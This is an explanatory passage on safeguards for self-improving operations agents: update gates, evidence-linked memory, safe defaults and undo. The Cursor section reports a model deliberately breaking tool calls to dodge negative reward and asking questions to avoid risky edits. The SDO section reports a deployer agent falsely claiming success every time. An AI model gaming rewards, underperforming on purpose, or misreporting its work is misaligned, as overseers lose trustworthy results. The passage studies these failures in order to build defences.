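An episode is one attempt at a repair or other task, from the first observation to the verdict. An infrastructure fault can make the verdict misleading. If a data centre loses its network connection while the shop's agent is rolling back a setting, the resulting failure is not evidence against the rollback. Discarding the episode loses one data point but adds no bias, as long as the network would have failed whatever the agent did.

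As with ignoring unknown verdicts, discarding adds bias if the agent's own action caused the fault. Suppose an agent makes 100 restarts and 100 rollbacks, and the team discards every episode in which the telemetry broke off:

| | Restart | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded episodes | 20 | 4 |
| Successes among the rest | 56 of 80 (70%) | 67 of 96 (70%) |
| Success rate if all discarded episodes were failures | 56% | 67% |
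| Success rate if all discarded episodes were successes | 76% | 71% |

The two repairs look equally good, but restarts may be much worse if the failed ones also cut off the telemetry. The difference in discarded episodes is a warning sign. With discard rates of 20% and 4%, a standard test needs about 61 episodes of each repair to detect the difference.

A team can reduce this bias by listing the reasons for discarding an episode in advance and applying them without looking at the verdict. It should also count an episode as a failure if the agent's action spoiled it.

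#### Discarded tool calls at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into this problem when it trained its coding model, Composer, on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

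At first, Cursor discarded examples in which its model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. For example, if a success earns +1 and a failure −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success averages a reward of −0.4, while a discarded attempt counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

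Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. An operations agent trained this way could learn to cut off its telemetry before a risky repair, or to hand every difficult incident to an engineer.

#### When the true result is out of reach

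Sometimes a reading is accurate but doesn't contain the answer the agent needs. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for small learning agents that run on Azure's physical machines. One of them, SmartHarvest, lends a customer's idle processor cores to other programs. To do this safely, it predicts how many cores the customer will need in the next 25 milliseconds.

If a customer with eight cores uses all eight, the reading doesn't show whether the customer needed only eight or would have used more. Recording "eight" would train the model to underestimate demand, so SmartHarvest discards these readings. This avoids wrong labels but also removes the busiest moments from the training data. A separate safeguard therefore measures how long customers' programs wait for a core and returns all borrowed cores if the wait gets too long.

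### Testing a lesson before the agent keeps it

An update gate is a test that a proposed change to the agent must pass before the agent keeps it. The simplest gate checks whether a lesson would have helped in the episode it came from, but passing is only weak evidence that the lesson will help in other situations. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that lessons often improved results on similar tasks but worsened them on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons without clear conditions did the most harm.

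Their gate, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. For the online shop, they could be:

- **Condition:** Checkout times out, the database is idle, and someone has lowered the connection limit since the last healthy reading.
- **Change in behaviour:** Restore the previous limit before trying anything else.
- **Expected effect:** The running database has the old limit, and customers can pay.
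- **Verifier:** A program reads the limit and makes a test purchase.

FGSE applies the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's scores with and without it on three sets of test cases. Eight target cases meet the lesson's condition but differ from the original episode, so the lesson should help. Sixteen falsification cases are ones where the lesson might do harm, such as cases at the edge of its condition or cases that resemble the original episode but need a different action. Sixteen regression cases come from an archive of tasks that the agent already solves.

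Each score runs from 0 to 1. By default, the agent keeps the lesson only if all of these are true:

- average gain on the target cases ≥ 0.03
- share of falsification cases failed ≤ 0.05
- average loss on the regression cases ≤ 0.01

A lesson fails a falsification case if it lowers the agent's score at all or the expected effect doesn't occur. If a lesson helps but is too broad, FGSE may narrow its condition once and test it again. In one example, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson raised the target score by 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 falsification cases, because it also applied to requests to cancel an event or create a second one. FGSE limited the lesson to requests to change the time of a single matching event. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the narrower lesson passed all 16 cases.

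In one run, FGSE kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 others that met the threshold for gain, and these failed 22.8% of their falsification cases on average. A gate that tested only for gain would have kept them.

Tang and colleagues compared FGSE with other methods on benchmarks that included WebArena (websites) and AppWorld (everyday apps). The table shows results with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. A harmful lesson is one that passed the gate but made results worse on other tasks.

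| Method | WebArena tasks solved | AppWorld goals completed | Harmful lessons among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, which keeps every addition | 26.4% | 68.2% | 7.9% |
| FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| FGSE without falsification cases | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| FGSE with a language model as judge | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |

Leaving out the falsification cases lowered success rates by only about three points but nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons. An agent can therefore accumulate bad rules with little effect on its average success. On WebArena, FGSE beat its best competitor by less than it beat ACE. With GPT-4o, FGSE solved 39.2% of tasks and that competitor solved 36.7%.

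The gate needs many runs. Testing 40 cases with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, unless the agent can reuse earlier results. For an operations agent, each run could require recreating a fault in a test system.

#### When the gate's own verdicts are noisy

FGSE's default thresholds leave little room for false failures. One failure in 16 cases is 6.25%, which exceeds the 5% limit. If each regression case either passes or fails, a single loss also exceeds the 1% limit. A lesson must therefore go through 32 cases without a recorded failure.

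If *b* is the monitor's false-failure rate and errors are independent, a flawless lesson gets through with probability (1 − *b*)³². Checking every case three times and taking the majority verdict helps considerably:

| False-failure rate of one check | Flawless lessons kept, one check per case | Flawless lessons kept, majority of three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 79% |
| 10% | 3% | 40% |

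With the monitor from the earlier examples (*b* = 5%), a single check per case would reject about four in five flawless lessons. Tang and colleagues' method can average scores over repeated runs, but averaging alone doesn't solve this problem, because one false failure in three runs still lowers a normal score of 1 to 0.67. FGSE counts any drop as a failure by default, so a team with a noisy monitor would have to tolerate small drops.

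The gain test has the opposite weakness. With eight cases that pass or fail, one extra success is a gain of 0.125, far above the threshold of 0.03. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each target case, a useless lesson will show a gain in 40% of tests. Such a lesson may do no direct harm, but it takes up memory and can distract the agent from a useful one.

Repeated checks don't help if the monitor makes the same mistake each time. Suppose a lesson is tested on 16 falsification cases and has a one in five chance of causing a failure in each. If the monitor's verdicts were always correct, the lesson would pass every case only 3% of the time. If the monitor misses 70% of those failures and falsely reports failure in 5% of the other cases, the lesson passes 19% of the time.

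Sixteen cases are also too few to give much confidence, even when every verdict is correct. A lesson with a true failure rate of 17% has a 5% chance of passing them all. A team would need 59 cases without a failure to rule out failure rates above 5% with 95% confidence. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the gate, which uses confidence intervals and fresh test cases, limits such errors. But their experiments used the simpler averages, and the proof doesn't correct for a verifier that is consistently wrong.

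No experiment with FGSE deliberately added errors to the gate's verdicts. The closest evidence is that the language-model judge let through more than twice as many harmful lessons as programmatic checks did. In RSE-Bench, SkillOpt and RethinkSkill both tested their lessons before keeping them, yet noise lowered the final score in at least 15 of the 16 combinations that used these methods.

### Keeping the evidence behind each lesson

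A gate can't catch every mistake, so an agent may also need to question a lesson when using it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, which makes this possible by linking each lesson to the run it came from. WikiTrace has no gate and never deletes a lesson.

WikiTrace stores three linked layers. The top layer contains short lessons, each with its condition and a note on whether the original run succeeded. The middle layer summarizes why each run succeeded or failed, and the bottom layer contains the complete records. The agent starts every task with all the lessons. It is instructed to look up the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails.

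The researchers first examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times in a row without memory. A language model traced 52% of the failures to a lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and didn't apply to the task in 41. In another 45 cases the agent misused a valid lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. Under one rule, a household task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, although the original run contradicted this.

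Lee and colleagues then tested WikiTrace on tasks such as simulated housework, science experiments and customer service. The last column of the table covers tasks that the agent had solved in most of its runs without memory:

| | Average score | Usually solved tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| The same lessons without sources | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

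The 9.7% in the first row comes from running the same agent again, so it reflects chance variation, not memory. Adding links to the sources halved the failures from wrong or inapplicable lessons, from 26 with lessons alone to 13. In the three text-based benchmarks, the agent opened sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones.

A record linked to the shop's false lesson about restarting the payment service could show that traffic was falling at the time and that the connection limit was still 20. This works only if the agent saved the telemetry and the telemetry contains that evidence. If a monitor reported a service as healthy during a gray failure, the record may look the same as one from a real recovery. Lee and colleagues used each benchmark's own success labels, so they did not test whether an agent can recognise false verdicts this way.

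### SDO, an operator with several safeguards

SDO, the operator that writes its own playbooks, combines several of these ideas. Li and colleagues built it to install applications from source code and keep them running.

An engineer first describes in plain language what a healthy application should do. One agent, the deployer, installs the application, and another, the health judge, writes programs that check whether it meets the description. After installation, these programs become SDO's first detectors. They run without a language model, so SDO uses tokens only when something goes wrong.

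SDO handles an incident as follows:

1. A detector reports a problem. SDO runs the detector again, which adds a delay of ten seconds, and treats the problem as a fluke if it has gone. This is a short version of the rules that require several failed checks in a row.
2. A third agent, the responder, looks for a matching playbook. Before following it, the responder checks that the described fault is really present. If nothing fits, it investigates from scratch.
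3. The responder works until every detector reports health. It cannot change the definition of health to finish sooner, because the health judge wrote the original checks.
4. The responder writes a playbook for the fault and a new detector that recognises it.
5. SDO records which detectors fired and which playbooks the responder used. If a detector often fires for no good reason, or misses a fault that its playbook could have solved, the responder can adjust it.
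6. When the application's code changes, SDO marks playbooks and detectors for review if they refer to something that the change renamed or removed.

SDO doesn't delete playbooks for lack of use, so it keeps its remedies for rare faults.

SDO's test for new memory entries is much weaker than FGSE's. SDO checks that a detector compiles and that the playbooks it names exist, but not whether the repair caused the recovery. It doesn't compare the repair with taking no action, so a useless restart could enter a playbook if the fault happened to end at the same time. SDO relies on the responder to notice later that a playbook doesn't fit.

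#### What the independent judge added

Li and colleagues measured the judge's effect while SDO installed 11 applications. An external program that imitated users decided whether each installation really worked.

| | Deployer alone | With independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Working installations | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Average time | 46 minutes | 107 minutes |
| Average tokens | 6.2 million | 21.9 million |

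Without the judge, the deployer reported success every time, even when it had left out a required database or several services. Its false-success rate was therefore 100% and its *J* was 0.

The judge multiplied token use per attempt by about 3.5. But only four of the 11 attempts without it produced a working installation, so each working installation took about 17 million tokens and 127 minutes. Per working installation, the judge increased token use by 28% and saved time.

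#### Playbooks compared with raw histories

To test SDO's memory, Li and colleagues used SREGym, a benchmark with 90 faults that researchers insert into running applications. They varied and combined the faults to create a series of 200 incidents in four applications. Because they had inserted the faults themselves, they could check both the diagnosis and the repair. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

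| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Raw histories, selected by similar wording | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Raw histories, searched by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| SDO's playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

The agent did worse with either kind of raw history than with no memory. Incidents with similar wording often had the same symptoms but a different cause. When the agent searched the histories itself, it tended to settle on the first plausible match and stick with it even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. WikiTrace also stores complete records but puts short lessons on top of them, so its agent usually opens a record to answer a specific question.

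SDO mainly made the agent faster. For new variants of known faults, the median time to resolution fell from 584 to 282 seconds, and token use fell from 5.4 million to 2.2 million. The agent resolved 18 of these 30 incidents with SDO and 19 without memory, so SDO showed no sign of improving accuracy on them.

SDO's detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in nine of 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults. The responder rejected them, and SDO resolved as many incidents as the agent without memory, but used a median of 17.7% more tokens. Rejecting a playbook for the wrong fault is easier than noticing a useless step in a playbook for the right one. The experiments did not measure how often false verdicts led to playbooks with useless steps.

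### Limiting what a bad lesson can do

If a wrong lesson gets past these checks, a team can still limit its effects by stopping the agent from acting on it or by undoing the action.

#### Safe defaults in SOL

SOL assumes that a model will sometimes be wrong. Its agents learn directly on customers' machines, so nobody can fully test their models in advance. SOL runs learning and acting as separate loops, which lets an agent take a safe action even if its model is slow or has failed. Developers have to supply five safeguards:

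- **Data check.** The agent discards impossible readings, such as more instructions per second than the processor can execute.
- **Model check.** SOL regularly compares the model's accuracy with a limit. If the model falls short, SOL blocks its predictions and uses a safe default. The model continues to learn in the background, so it can recover.
- **Expiry time.** Each prediction is valid only for a short time. If no valid prediction arrives, the agent takes a cautious action.
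- **Outcome check.** Independently of the model, the agent measures signs of harm to customers or machines and stops acting if they exceed a limit.
- **Clean-up.** An engineer who knows nothing about the agent can stop it and restore the normal settings with one command.

SmartOverclock, for example, learns when running a processor above its normal speed is worth the extra power. If its choices over the last ten seconds did worse than normal speed would be expected to do, SOL ignores the model and selects normal speed, except for occasional experiments. SOL also returns to normal speed if no valid prediction arrives for five seconds. In one failure test, Wang and colleagues found that power use rose by 18% with the safeguards and by 268% without them.

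Another agent, SmartMemory, checks itself against evidence that doesn't depend on its own choices. It decides how often to scan different areas of memory to see which ones programs use. For the check, it scans a random 10% of areas as often as possible. If its usual scans would have missed more than 25% of the activity in this sample, it switches to a more cautious rule. An operations agent could similarly be checked against a random sample of incidents that engineers investigate thoroughly, and if it did poorly, it could default to asking an engineer.

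SOL's agents get feedback within milliseconds or minutes. If a repair's harm appears a week later, the outcome check comes too late to prevent it, but it can still stop the agent from repeating the repair.

#### Undoing repairs in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe an operations agent that can undo its repairs. Before a repair, STRATUS saves the state of the system and calculates its severity:

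severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers that reflect how much each problem matters. STRATUS then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity. It keeps the changes if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, it goes back through the list of changes and reverses them. For example, if installing a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 30, STRATUS restores the old version and the severity returns to 15.

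STRATUS either blocks commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. It lets only one agent change the system at a time. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo isn't always possible, for example when a command has affected an outside system.

They measured how much undoing helps on 13 repair tasks from AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o:

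| | Tasks solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undoing | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped STRATUS little unless it first undid the failed attempt. Undoing failed attempts can also make the agent's records cleaner, because a later success can't depend on changes they left behind.

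The undo depends on accurate telemetry. Suppose the shop's agent restores the connection limit to 200, and an unrelated fault sets off ten alerts a moment later. The severity rises, so STRATUS would set the limit back to 20. If a useless action silences an alert, the severity falls and STRATUS keeps the change. To make such false successes less likely, STRATUS ends an incident only when the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and the system's components are healthy.

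These checks don't show why the system recovered. On ITBench, another benchmark for operations agents, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 repair tasks. In eight tasks, restarting the affected programs removed the inserted fault because the benchmark could no longer find those programs. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting might not work for lasting faults such as a wrong setting. An agent that learned from these successes would overrate restarts, and undoing a later restart wouldn't correct what it had learned.

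*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, lists reversible actions among the recommended practices for agents but notes that the evidence comes mainly from software repositories and test systems.

#### Removing a lesson

To remove a bad lesson, a team needs to know that it's bad, where it came from and what else it influenced. FGSE looks for bad lessons by updating a violation score after each use:

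new score = *r* × old score + (1 − *r*) × violation

The violation is 1 if the expected effect didn't occur or the result was too poor, and 0 otherwise. When the score exceeds 0.10, the agent stops using the lesson and archives it. Without this step, the share of uses with a violation rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

The speed of removal depends on *r*. With *r* = 0.9, the score reaches 0.10 after one violation and exceeds it after the next. A lesson that fails half the time would last about four uses. If the monitor reports false failures in 5% of uses, a good lesson would last about 40 uses, though an engineer could restore it from the archive. A bad lesson that the monitor always rates as a success would never leave memory.

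Suppose engineers discover that a monitor was broken during the first week of March. If every lesson has a link to its source, as in WikiTrace, they can find all the lessons from that week. If the agent also stores each change in a version-control system, as SDO does, they can see exactly what to reverse. But SDO often merges and rewrites its playbooks, so the engineers might still have to separate good advice from bad by hand.

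Removing a mistaken lesson may not undo its effects. If the lesson led the agent to restart servers for two months, the records from those months contain many restarts and few alternatives, and the agent may have drawn newer lessons from those records. The team would have to review those lessons too. If training has already changed the model's weights, the team would have to restore an older version and repeat the later training without the bad episodes.

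### Errors caught, delay and cost

The table compares the safeguards. Where researchers measured the delay or cost, it gives their figures.

| Safeguard | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding spoiled episodes | Infrastructure faults unrelated to the action | Failures that the agent itself caused | None | Lost data |
| Persistent alarms in SDO | Brief flukes | False alarms that last longer | 10 seconds | Very low |
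| Independent judge in SDO | Premature claims of success | Faults that its checks don't cover | 61 minutes per installation | 15.7 million tokens per installation |
| FGSE's gate | Lessons that are too broad or disrupt working behaviour | Errors that the verifier repeats | Up to 80 runs per lesson | A test system and suitable cases |
| Links to sources in WikiTrace | Lessons that the original run contradicts | False verdicts that left no trace in the records | Time to read the source | Storage and tokens |
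| Memory review in SDO | References to renamed or removed parts | Repairs that have stopped working for other reasons | Until the next review | Tokens for the review |
| Checks and defaults in SOL | Bad data, poor models and outdated predictions | Harm that the chosen measures don't show | Milliseconds to minutes | Lower efficiency while the default applies |
| Undo in STRATUS | Repairs that raise the severity | Useless repairs and silenced alerts | 739 seconds per task, including retries | $0.71 per task, including retries |
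| FGSE's violation score | Lessons that repeatedly fail in use | Lessons that the monitor wrongly rates as successful | Several uses | Very low |

Rewriting the instruction for lessons is cheaper than most of these, but it didn't work for every model.

Several safeguards that share a monitor help less than the table might suggest. Suppose a system uses one monitor to judge repairs, score the gate's test cases and decide when to remove a lesson. If that monitor always reports "healthy" after a restart, a bad lesson about restarts can pass all three checks. A test purchase at any of these checks could expose the error.

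A team also has to weigh the delay against how urgent the decision is. During an outage, it can usually wait ten seconds to confirm an alarm, but not for 80 test runs. As in an alert storm, the agent can repair the fault first, with a way to reverse the change ready, and test the lesson afterwards.
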